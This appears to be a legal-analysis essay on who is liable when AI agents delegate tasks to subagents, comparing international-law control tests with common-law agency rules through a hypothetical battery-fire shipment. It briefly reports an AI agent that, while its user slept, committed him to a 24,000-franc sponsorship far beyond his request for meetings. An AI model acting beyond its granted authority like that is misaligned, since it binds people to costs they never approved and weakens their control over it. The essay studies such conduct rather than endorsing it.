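# Who is liable when AI agents delegate: effective control, overall control and agency law tested on real deployments

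## Delegation chains and the legal question they raise

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching, writing code, sending messages and spending money. Agents now hand parts of their work to other agents. For example, one agent splits a person's request into pieces, other agents carry them out, and some of those agents call on other companies' software or on people. The sequence of people, companies and agents through which a task passes is a delegation chain. When something at the far end of a chain injures someone outside it, a court has to decide which person or company pays.

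International courts have developed two tests, effective control and overall control, for deciding when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. Common-law courts, in England, the United States and elsewhere, have had to decide when an employer or other principal (the person for whom an agent acts) is liable for the acts of those who do the work. Whether any of these rules fits a chain of AI agents depends a good deal on how the chain operates.

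### How an orchestrator passes on a task

An orchestrator is an agent that receives a task, divides it and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from June 2025, describes this process in one research product. A lead agent receives the user's question, makes a plan and saves it. It then starts several subagents and writes each a brief that gives the objective, the answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The subagents search separately and report back. The lead agent merges their results and starts more subagents if there are gaps.

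The subagents' work depends heavily on the briefs the lead agent gives them. In early versions the lead wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Engineers wrote the prompt that taught the lead how to write briefs, but no human wrote the briefs themselves. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. So the people who "instructed" a subagent did so only indirectly, through general instructions to the lead.

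An ordinary subagent also starts without the parent agent's conversation or the results of the parent's earlier work, according to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models. It has its own standing instructions, its tool definitions, one piece of text from the parent and usually a shared project file. (A variant, the fork, copies the whole conversation.) Only the subagent's final message reaches the parent, which may summarise it again for the user.

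Subagents receive access more readily than information. Unless the developer lists a smaller set, a subagent in this kit inherits every tool that subagents can use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes instead that an agent pass on only the permissions a delegated task needs, so that a compromised subagent cannot endanger the whole system. This proposal does not describe common practice. For now, a subagent may well be able to use a company's payment account without having received the instruction that explained when not to use it.

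Delegation can involve large numbers of agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports an experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Staff supplied 60 statements to prove and assigned the roles, but no researcher steered the work after that. A year earlier, Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, had doubted that systems of a hundred or more agents would be practical any time soon.

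*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that Jordi Weinstock, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worries that no human can easily reconstruct the delegation chain once a task has spread over thousands of subagents. Martin's experiment suggests that the number of agents is only part of the problem. Its thousand agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in one shared database, and a monitor reviewed every action. One company ran the whole system and could check the records afterward. Reconstruction gets much harder when the parts belong to different firms.

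### One crate, four arrangements

For example, a maker of surveying instruments is going to exhibit at a trade fair abroad. Its logistics manager asks an orchestrator agent to book display screens for the stand and ship the company's demonstration unit, mentioning in passing that the unit contains a large lithium battery, which carriers treat as dangerous goods. The orchestrator gives the screens to one subagent and the freight to another. Its freight brief includes the size, weight, address and date but not the battery. The crate travels as ordinary cargo, the battery catches fire in the carrier's van, and the fire destroys the stand of another exhibitor, who has no contract with the instrument maker.

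The same job can run through four arrangements, and the answers to some simple factual questions change each time.

| Arrangement | Who chose | Who instructed | Who could stop it | Who holds a record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subagents inside one company | The maker's staff set up the system; its orchestrator picked the subagent | The orchestrator, working from the manager's request | The maker, at any moment | The maker, if it keeps logs |
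| Another company's model inside a deployer's product | The maker, or the vendor of its booking software, chose the model | The orchestrator, within limits that the model provider and the vendor set | The maker, by withdrawing access; the provider, by cutting off service | The maker has the bookings; the provider has whatever prompts and outputs it retains |
| An outside agent, chosen while the task is running | The orchestrator chose a freight broker's agent, which chose a carrier's agent | Each agent instructed the next | The maker can cancel its order with the broker; only the broker or the carrier can stop the van | Each firm has its own part |
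| A human whom an agent hires | The orchestrator, through a work platform | The orchestrator, in the job posting | The worker, by asking or refusing; the maker and the platform, by cancelling | The maker and the platform have the messages; what the worker saw may exist only in memory |

In the one-company version, the maker runs everything on its own servers, including a model whose files anyone may download. The maker is the only operator of the software that could be sued, and the dispute is over whether it was at fault or is liable even without fault.

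Most firms don't work that way. Gabison and Xian found that companies selling agent products largely take their models from outside providers. The instrument maker is then the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems, money or data. A model provider trains and runs the model, and a software vendor may sit between the two. Each had some part in the missing sentence. The provider trained a model that left it out, the vendor wrote the general prompt on how to brief subagents, and the maker gave the system a job involving dangerous goods.

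When the orchestrator hires outside agents, each contract is between only two parties. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A may have no contract with C and no technical means of monitoring it, and B may prefer not to reveal its supplier to its client. They propose that B check C's work and send A a signed summary, so that A in effect monitors B's ability to monitor. This would help with late or botched deliveries, but less with the crate, because a broker's agent that was never told about the battery could truthfully sign off the booking as complete.

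A court would also find less hierarchy here. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. The broker's agent is closer to such a peer, because it takes the maker's order but works for the broker.

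The last arrangement differs again because a person packs the crate. The packer can see the battery, ask about it and refuse the job. The packer can also be careless, and the other exhibitor can sue them. Software already does some of the managing in work like this. Tomašev and colleagues point to ride-hailing and logistics, where firms use it to allocate tasks and set performance targets for human workers.

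### Attribution, vicarious liability and direct liability

Arguments about AI agents often conflate three legal questions: whose act it was, who is liable for a wrong even without being at fault, and who was careless.

Attribution means treating one actor's conduct as another's. If the freight subagent's booking counts as the maker's, the maker owes the carrier's fee even if nobody did anything wrong. Effective control and overall control are tests for attributing a group's conduct to a state. Whether the state broke any obligation is a separate question.

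Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The basic case is employment. Under the American rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. If the maker employs the packer, and the packer carelessly ignores a battery in plain view, the maker must pay even if it hired carefully. The maker is vicariously liable only if someone else has committed a wrong.

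Direct liability is liability for one's own fault. Gabison and Xian describe two forms that matter for delegation, negligent selection and negligent supervision. A company that picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts picking others, Gabison and Xian think a claim is more likely to rest on negligent supervision. The amount of supervision required depends on the stakes. In their example, an agent ordering building materials for a public library needs more supervision than one booking a holiday. For the instrument maker, the question would be whether its staff had tested if hazard information reaches the freight subagent, or had told the system to pass it on.

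The same evidence can help or hurt the maker, depending on the legal question before the court. Suppose nobody at the maker ever looked at a message between the agents. Under a test of specific control, this helps the maker because it didn't direct any particular act. It may also help if the claim is for vicarious liability, because a hands-off relationship looks more like that of a client and an independent contractor, and a principal is not usually liable for an independent contractor's wrongs. In a negligence claim, however, the failure to look at the messages is the very carelessness the claimant alleges.

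### Why the claim must reach a person or company

The other exhibitor cannot sue the freight subagent because an AI agent is not a legal person. It owes no legal duties and owns nothing with which to pay damages. Unless a human being or a company is liable, the victim bears the loss.

The fullest recent account of the consequences in English law is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology. It covers unintended harm. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises it as saying that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's failures, though an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious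 liability requires another legal person who is itself liable. The maker would therefore be vicariously liable if the logistics manager had read the booking and carelessly approved it, but not if no human was careless.

Some duties close that gap. An employer must provide its staff with a safe system of work, and a hospital must treat its patients safely. Lawyers call these duties non-delegable because neither party can discharge them merely by handing the job to someone else. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's view that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the duty exists to prevent, even if the party was not negligent in using the AI. A stranger whose stand burns down at a trade fair probably can't point to such a duty.

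That leaves carelessness, on which the taskforce is fairly generous to claimants. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that, for false statements by chatbots, the taskforce advises focusing on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than on the output itself. The same approach would suit a bad booking. According to Whittaker, developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable, though the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee. Where several firms were each careless and no single lapse was enough to cause the fire, a court may accept that each made a material contribution to the damage. If nobody was careless and no contract or stricter rule applies, the other exhibitor bears the loss.

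Gabison and Xian, writing about American law, are more willing to use vicarious liability. They assume that a principal has enough control over its AI agents to trigger it, though they concede that current agents cannot consent to an agency relationship as a person would. They and the taskforce disagree about whether "another's wrong" must be the wrong of a person. The taskforce's position seems stronger under existing doctrine, because vicarious liability passes on a liability that the wrongdoer already has, and software has none. But the taskforce's statement does not bind courts, and Whittaker notes that very few AI liability cases have reached court.

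The instrument view treats the agent as a tool, so whatever it does is the act of whoever uses it. This makes attribution easy but doesn't establish fault, because a court in a negligence case would still have to find that the maker used its tool carelessly. The view also works less well for the broker's agent, because both the broker and the maker could be said to be using it.

### What a good standard should do

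A good standard should put liability on a party that can pay compensation and could have prevented the harm. Otherwise, a judgment will fail either to compensate the victim or to prevent harm. Gabison and Xian borrow the economists' version of this standard, which puts liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. They add that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. English law already gives some weight to the ability to prevent harm. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce would hold a developer or deployer liable for a bad actor's misuse if it had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it.

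Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner to hold accountable. Their easy case, which Farrar describes, is MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city ran the chatbot and could fix it. The hard cases are dangerous systems with no identifiable owner. Having an owner is not always enough, because the owner may be a company with no assets or insurance.

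Existing records should also be enough to prove whether the standard is met. A test that depends on who directed this particular booking requires at least the brief that the freight subagent received. Getting that brief is feasible inside one company. In Anthropic's kit, for example, messages from a subagent carry an identifier that links them to the call that started it, so an operator can reconstruct the link if it saves its traces (the time-ordered records of instructions, messages and tool calls). In a chain of three firms, the victim would have to get matching records from all three, without necessarily knowing who they are.

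A liability rule should also not reward deliberate ignorance. Suppose one instrument maker reviews the briefs its agents write, restricts their tools and keeps full logs, while another types a one-line goal, grants access to everything and switches logging off. If liability depends on detailed direction, the first company's oversight becomes evidence against it, while the second company has a defence. A rule that needs no proof of control would remove that advantage, but it could also hold liable a company, such as a distant model provider, that had no realistic way of knowing about the battery.

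## Nicaragua, Tadić and the Bosnian Genocide case: effective control and overall control

Effective control and overall control come from three judgments about governments that backed armed groups abroad. One concerned Nicaragua and the other two Bosnia.

### Nicaragua: support without direction

In the 1980s the United States backed the Contras, armed groups fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and Nicaragua sued. The International Court of Justice (1986), which hears disputes between states, found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, one of the two main Contra forces. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, said in a sworn statement that the CIA chose or approved the group's leaders and paid them, supplied everything from mortars to boots, and passed on intelligence about Nicaraguan troop movements. He said the CIA told the FDN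 in 1983 not to destroy crops and in 1984 to destroy them. Press reports put the Contras at about 500 men in December 1981 and 12,000 by November 1983.

The Court accepted that American advisers had at least worked closely with the Contras in planning a number of operations, but not that the United States had devised them all. Nicaragua argued that the United States must have decided the timing of the offensives, because new American money came before each one. The Court replied that even if an offensive had to wait for money, it did not follow that the money was sent to start that offensive.

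Nicaragua wanted to hold the United States responsible for killings, kidnappings and torture by the Contras. One way was to show that the Contras were in effect an organ of the United States, a part of the state like its army. The Court required "complete dependence" on the United States for this, as well as American control. A congressional committee had reported in 1983 that the United States could control the Contras only by stopping aid. The Court regarded this as potential control and wanted proof that the United States had actually used it in all areas of the Contras' activity. It also noted that the Contras kept fighting after military aid ended in 1984. The Court found the evidence insufficient, although it thought the Contras had been completely dependent in the first years.

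Failing that, Nicaragua could try to attribute particular abuses to the United States. For this, the Court introduced the test of effective control. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had such control of the operations in which the abuses happened. Even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in financing, training and equipping the Contras, choosing their targets and planning their whole operation would not have been enough in itself, because the Contras could have committed the abuses without American control.

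Another part of the judgment indicates what would have been enough. In early 1984, Latin American operatives laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. A US agency paid and instructed them, and American agents supervised their work. The Court held the United States responsible for the mining and for attacks on oil installations and other targets that American agents had helped plan, direct and support. The Contras received far more American help overall, but in the minelayers' case the Court could see who directed the operation.

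The International Court of Justice did not attribute the Contras' abuses to the United States, but the United States still had to answer for its own conduct. The Court found that a US agency had supplied the FDN with a manual on psychological warfare. The manual discouraged indiscriminate violence, but it also advised "neutralizing" judges and officials for propaganda purposes and considered the possible need to shoot civilians who tried to leave a town. The congressional committee blamed negligence, since most CIA officials first heard of the manual from the news. The Court held the United States responsible for encouraging unlawful acts by distributing the manual, but not for any such acts that the Contras then committed. The manual is about as close as the case comes to a standing prompt for software agents, because it was badly supervised general guidance for fighters who then acted on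 their own.

### Tadić: one rule for groups, another for individuals

Thirteen years later the ICTY (1999), the UN tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars, rejected this approach for organised groups. It was hearing an appeal in the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Although Yugoslavia was not on trial, the appeals judges reasoned that courts must use the same test of whether fighters act for a state, both to classify a war and to decide whether the state is responsible.

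The appeal judges in Tadić reasoned that attribution rules exist partly to stop states from acting through private people and then disowning them. They saw no reason why the threshold for control had to be high in every situation, and they made it depend on who was acting.

If a state hires one person to kidnap an official or blow up a power station, the claimant must prove that the state gave specific instructions for the unlawful act or publicly approved it afterwards. The judges applied the same rule to unorganised groups, citing the Iranian students who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Nobody had shown that Iran ordered the attack, so the attack was not Iran's act, though Iran was responsible for failing to prevent it. Once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed the occupation, the students became agents of the state.

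An organised group has a chain of command and a set of rules, and its members normally do what the group and its head expect of them. A state that controls the group as a whole therefore doesn't have to direct each member. Overall control requires the state to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, not just provide money, weapons or training. The state doesn't have to choose the targets or order any crime, and it is responsible even for acts that go against its instructions. The *Tadić* judges took this last rule from the law on a state's own soldiers. In *Youmans* (1926), a claims commission held Mexico liable after Mexican soldiers ordered to protect some Americans joined the mob that killed them.

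The tribunal also argued, less convincingly, that other courts had already departed from the Nicaragua test. In *Yeager*, a claims tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their home and searched them at the airport, and it did not look for specific instructions. But the guards were doing the work of customs, immigration and security officers with the new government's knowledge, which is a separate ground for attribution. In *Loizidou v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had "effective overall control" of northern Cyprus, but it based this on the large number of Turkish troops there, and the case concerned a local administration rather than a militia.

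### Article 8: instructions, direction or control

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, wrote the Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what private people do if it instructed them to do it, or directed or controlled them while they did it.

Instructions are the simplest route. A state recruits private people and tells them what to do, as in the mining of Nicaragua's ports. Direction and control cover operations that the state runs without necessarily ordering each act. Mačák, who applies the article to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three autonomous standards, and the Commission's commentary also treats any one of them as sufficient. Whichever one a claimant relies on must relate to the conduct in dispute, so a general situation of dependence and support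 is not enough.

The commentary also covers people who act unlawfully while carrying out a lawful task. The state is generally not responsible for such acts, but it may be if the act was incidental to the mission rather than clearly beyond it. If the state had effective control of the operation, it is responsible even if the people carrying it out ignored a particular instruction.

The Tadić judges would hold states responsible more readily. In their example, a government asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective mistreats the diplomat. They would hold the government responsible because it entrusted the detective with the task. This view is hard to reconcile with the commentary, and the disagreement matters for AI agents because their harmful acts will often be lawful tasks done badly.

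Attribution is much simpler for state organs. Under Articles 4 and 7, a state is responsible for whatever its organs do in that capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Claimants therefore have a reason to try to prove that a group is an organ in all but name.

### Bosnian Genocide: why the Court kept effective control

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces set out to kill the Muslim men of Srebrenica, and international judges have found that the massacre was genocide. Bosnia and Herzegovina argued that Yugoslavia, and so its successor Serbia, was responsible. The International Court of Justice (2007) had to choose between its own effective control test and the tribunal's overall control test.

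The Court first considered complete dependence, which the Tadić judges had treated as part of effective control, and confirmed that the two tests were separate. Complete dependence applies only in exceptional cases, where a group is merely the state's instrument and its independence is "purely fictitious". Yugoslavia had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, and the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most significant operations without its support. But the two leaderships had disagreed over strategy, which the Court took as evidence of a limited but real independence.

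The Court then applied the effective control test under Article 8 to the operations in which the killings took place. Bosnia argued that genocide is made up of many acts spread over time and place, so the judges should assess control over the whole campaign. The Court refused, holding that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless there is a clearly expressed special rule.

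The Court rejected overall control partly because the tribunal tried individuals and had no need to rule on state responsibility, so its view on that question carried less authority. The Court also said that the test for whether a war is international need not be the test for whether a state is responsible for its allies' acts. A state may be involved enough in a war to make it international without being responsible for everything its allies do there. The Court left open whether overall control is the right test for classifying wars. Its most important argument was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. The Court thought overall control stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

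One dissenting judge at the International Court of Justice considered overall control more appropriate where the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes. This seems right for such cases, since general support for a group whose purpose is criminal is support for its crimes. But this reasoning would not cover a state whose allies commit a crime it never had in mind, and the majority's argument about a state's own conduct is strongest in that kind of case.

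The Court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without Belgrade's instructions or effective control, so the genocide was not Yugoslavia's act. The Court also rejected complicity, because the evidence did not conclusively show that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision while they were still supplying aid.

The Court did find that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Under the Genocide Convention, a state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide once it knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved. Yugoslavia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Convention did, had good reason to see the danger, and did nothing. The possibility that any effort might have failed was no defence. The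 Court limited this reasoning to the Genocide Convention and did not establish a general duty to prevent wrongs by others.

### The other "effective control"

International criminal lawyers also use "effective control" to describe a superior's power over subordinates. A military or civilian superior can be guilty for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but the prosecution must prove that the superior had effective control over them. *Superior responsibility*, an entry in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor body, quotes the definition from the *Čelebići* appeal of 2001, "a material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". How the superior exercises that control does not matter. According to the IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*, there is no fixed list of indicators, but the evidence must show that the accused actually had the power to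 prevent or punish.

A person can give orders to troops without having effective control over them. Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, had great influence in central Bosnia and at times issued orders to the troops. The trial judges nevertheless found, in extracts collected by the Case Matrix Network, that he lacked effective control because he had no authority to prevent or punish crimes. IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence* records that the *Čelebići* judges had likewise held that substantial influence is not enough. A superior who gave no orders but could have stopped the crimes may still be guilty.

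| Standard | What someone must prove | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete dependence | The group is merely the state's instrument, with no real autonomy | The state answers for the group as it would for its own army |
| Instructions, direction or effective control (Article 8) | The state instructed, directed or controlled the particular operation | The state answers for violations in that operation |
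| Overall control (Tadić) | The state supported an organised group and helped to organise, coordinate or plan its activities | The state answers for the group's acts generally |
| Effective control in command responsibility | A superior had the material ability to prevent or punish | The superior may be guilty of failing to act |

Writers on AI who call for "effective control" may therefore mean different things. A company that can shut an agent down at any moment has something like a commander's effective control over it, but did not necessarily direct the operation in which the agent did harm.

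### Whose act is a machine's attack?

Lawyers have tried to apply these rules to military AI, and they disagree about whether control needs to be proved at all. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) proposes that if a state ever fields a weapon that can change its own rules of operation beyond a preset framework, it might be fairer to treat the weapon as a state agent, akin to an organ. The state would then presumably be responsible for the weapon's unexpected attacks too, as it is for those of a disobedient soldier.

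An EU-funded research project came to a similar result without a new category. Its summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, concludes that existing law allows a wrongful act resulting from military AI to count as the act of the state that fields it. The researchers found that the main difficulty is the unsettled question of how the law of war classifies targeting mistakes. If a mistaken strike breaches no obligation, attributing it to the state doesn't help the victims.

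An article in the humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) favours the Yugoslavia tribunal's overall control test. It argues that proving a state "directed or enforced" a violation is extremely difficult, because humans have less and less control over these weapons and the algorithms are opaque.

The EU project has the better argument for the ordinary case. When a state's own soldiers launch an autonomous weapon, the launch is the conduct of a state organ, so Article 8 is not needed. Control becomes an issue when a militia or a contractor uses a system that a state supplied. Control is hard to prove in that situation, but a little less hard than the phrase "directed or enforced" suggests, because the International Court of Justice requires the state to have controlled the operation, not to have ordered the violation. Overall control would be easier to prove, but the Court rejected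 that test because it would make the state answer for choices that the militia made for itself.

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a state may be responsible both for using AI unlawfully and for failing to ensure, while developing or buying a system, that the system complies with international law. The second kind of responsibility concerns what officials did before deployment, so it does not depend on whether a later attack is attributed to the state.

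### Group, individual or organ: the tests applied to subagents

Article 8 does not apply between private companies, and no court would decide the case of the burnt exhibition stand by citing Nicaragua. At most, the two tests help sort the facts. Even that use is open to a serious objection, because judges designed both tests for human groups with wills of their own. The Contras remained responsible for their abuses when the Court declined to attribute them to the United States, but if a court declines to attribute the freight subagent's booking to the instrument maker, there is no other person or group who made it.

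The tests still distinguish general support from specific direction, whether or not the last actor has a will. Training a model and keeping it available is general support, while telling a subagent to book a particular crate on a particular van is specific direction.

The reply works, but mostly for relations between companies. In a delegation chain, the deployer most resembles the Contras, because it is an organisation with its own aims that relies on someone else's technology. The model provider resembles the United States, because it trained the system, the deployer may be unable to work without it, and it can cut off the supply. Under effective control, the provider would not be responsible for the fire, because it played no part in the shipment. It would probably not be responsible under overall control either, since supplying and training are not enough without some part in planning.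 A software vendor that designed the maker's whole freight-booking process would be more likely to be responsible under overall control, but under effective control it would still not be responsible unless it ran the booking.

The subagents are harder to classify. An orchestrator and its subagents look like an organised group, with a hierarchy, a division of labour and rules. But the Tadić judges also assumed that members normally conform to the group, so that control at the top reaches the bottom. That assumption fits Anthropic's research system less well, because small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. The Bosnian Serb army also had its own leaders and aims, whereas the thousand agents in Martin's proof experiment had no existence apart from the company that started them.

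The lone individual is a better model for an outside agent that takes on a single job, such as the freight broker's. Under the tribunal's main rule, the maker would not be responsible for the booking, because it never instructed anyone to send a lithium battery as ordinary cargo. Under the tribunal's detective example, it would be responsible because it asked for the task. Under the Commission's commentary, the answer would depend on whether the faulty booking was incidental to the mission, which it surely was, since the mission was to make the booking.

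Subagents that a company runs on its own machines most closely resemble state organs. The company supplies all of a subagent's instructions, tools and access, and the subagent stops when the company ends the process. The Contras, by contrast, kept fighting when military aid stopped. If a subagent is treated as an organ, the company would answer for everything it did in that role, including acts the company had forbidden. This is close to the instrument view in private law.

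However, in 1986 the Court distinguished the potential for control from its actual use, and a company that leaves a thousand agents to run unwatched has a great deal of potential control but exercises little. Read strictly, the test for complete dependence might not be satisfied. But the Court insisted on actual control because the Contras' dependence on aid had not necessarily ended their independence. A subagent may choose its own steps, but it has no separate cause and can't carry on without its operator, so there is less reason to insist on proof of actual control.

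A hosted model complicates this, because both the provider and the deployer can stop it. Under international law, a state that puts one of its organs at another authority's disposal is not responsible for what the organ does on that authority's behalf. By analogy, the maker, not the provider, would be responsible for a booking that a hosted model made on the maker's behalf. The analogy is weaker where the provider keeps its own limits on what the model may do, and weaker still where those limits caused the harm.

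The result also depends on how large an "operation" is. If the operation is getting the demonstration unit to the fair, the maker's manager directed it and effective control is easy to show. If it is only the booking that left out the battery, no human directed it. The Court's refusal to assess control over a whole campaign favours the narrower view, but even a military operation contains many individual acts. A single delegated task, from the manager's request to the delivered crate, seems the more natural unit. Effective control would then reach the person who set the task more often than its reputation suggests, but not a company that gives its agents a broad standing goal and lets them find their own tasks.

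Under the reasoning of the 2007 judgment, knowing nothing might not protect that company. The Court held Yugoslavia responsible for failing to use its influence to prevent the genocide when it had reason to see the danger, though not for the genocide itself. In the crate example, the maker could cancel the shipment, and its manager knew about the battery. The model provider could cut off the service but had no particular reason to suspect a fire. By the same reasoning, a company with the power to stop the harm would be responsible only if it knew or should have known of the risk, so the maker could not escape by switching off its logs if it should have known anyway. However, the Court took the duty to prevent genocide from a treaty, so a claimant suing a company would have to find a comparable duty in private law.

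## Employers, contractors and subagents: the common law of agency applied to software

Private law also bases liability on control, but it often requires less of it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required proof that the United States had used its power over the Contras. An employer, by contrast, is liable for its staff's careless work because it has the right to direct them, even if it never does. For example, an instrument maker that left its shipping clerk entirely alone would still be the clerk's employer.

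The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the standard American statement of these rules, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in 2006. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes its definition, under which agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first.

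### What a principal answers for

Suppose for now that the instrument maker's shipping clerk is human, and that the manager tells the clerk to ship the demonstration unit. The clerk has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the manager wants, based on what the manager has said and done. That authority covers anything necessary or incidental to shipping the unit, so the clerk may choose a carrier and sign its form even though the manager mentioned neither.

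An agent has apparent authority when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorized. If the maker has paid for the clerk's last ten bookings, the carrier can hold the maker to an eleventh, even if the manager had privately forbidden it. The clerk can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to be authorized.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a company head who honoured the wrong prices that the company's software had quoted to customers. If a salesperson had quoted those prices without authority, honouring them would have been ratification.

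*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If the agent had been human, a request for meetings would hardly have given it actual authority to spend that much. Apparent authority would depend on what Heyneman himself had done to make the organisers think the agent could commit him, such as letting it write from his own account.

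Authority mostly settles who is party to a contract. For injuries, the Restatement has further rules. A principal is liable for wrongful conduct that it authorised or ratified, and for some wrongs, such as false statements, that an agent commits with apparent authority. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An employee, for this purpose, is an agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. A client who controls only the result has hired an independent contractor. (The same test applies to people whom an AI agent hires.)

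Employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or otherwise act subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course that serves no purpose of the employer. Lawyers call a minor deviation a detour and a complete departure a frolic. Courts have sometimes interpreted the scope of employment broadly in favor of victims. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship at night opened the valves of the dry dock holding it, damaging both the ship and the dock. The government was held liable even though the sailor was hardly serving its purposes, because damage by crew members coming and going was a foreseeable risk of keeping a crew there.

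Finally, a principal is liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, if the harm was foreseeable. If the human clerk carelessly left the battery off the shipping form, the maker might be liable both for the clerk's mistake and for never having trained the clerk in dangerous goods.

### When an agent appoints another agent

In law, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal, and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal. An agent normally has no power to appoint one, because the principal chose that agent and nobody else. Kolt gives the two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. An agent may also do so in an emergency or other unforeseen event, when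 the agent cannot reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests.

For example, if the instrument maker hires a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others, it knows that one of the forwarder's employees will do the work. That employee is legally a subagent and owes duties to both the forwarder and the maker. If their instructions conflict, the maker's generally prevail.

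Both companies may be responsible for what the employee does. The forwarder is responsible to the maker because it appointed the employee, and to outsiders because it is the employer. The employee's authorised acts have the same legal effect as the forwarder's own, so the booking binds the maker. The maker is also liable to an injured outsider if it authorised the wrongful conduct or delegated carelessly. It isn't automatically liable for every careless act by the forwarder's staff, because the forwarder will often be an independent contractor.

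By contrast, a manager who hires a clerk for their company doesn't become the clerk's principal. The Restatement calls them coagents, since both work for the company, and the manager isn't liable for the clerk's mistakes just because they hired the clerk. An orchestrator that starts subagents on its own company's servers is closer to this manager than to the freight forwarder, even though software and agency law both use the word "subagent".

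The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* explains why software cannot be a legal subagent even when a separate firm supplies it. A legal subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the appointing agent. Software has nothing to pay with, and developers' instructions override users' for safety and security reasons. In the paper's example, a fictional literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers would itself have to be the author's legal agent, fully responsible for whatever its software does. An American court has moved towards treating the firm as the agent by allowing a claim that a vendor of hiring software acted as an employer's agent.

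### One worker, two employers

Two companies often have a say in what a hosted model does, and courts have faced a similar situation with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour board in Liverpool hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The driver carelessly injured a man. The hire contract made the driver the stevedores' servant, but the board paid him and could dismiss him. The stevedores could tell him which cargo to lift but not how to work the crane, and he testified that he took orders from nobody.

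The House of Lords held the board liable. An employer who lends out a worker can shift responsibility to the borrower only in exceptional cases. The contract between the two companies did not determine who was liable to the injured man.

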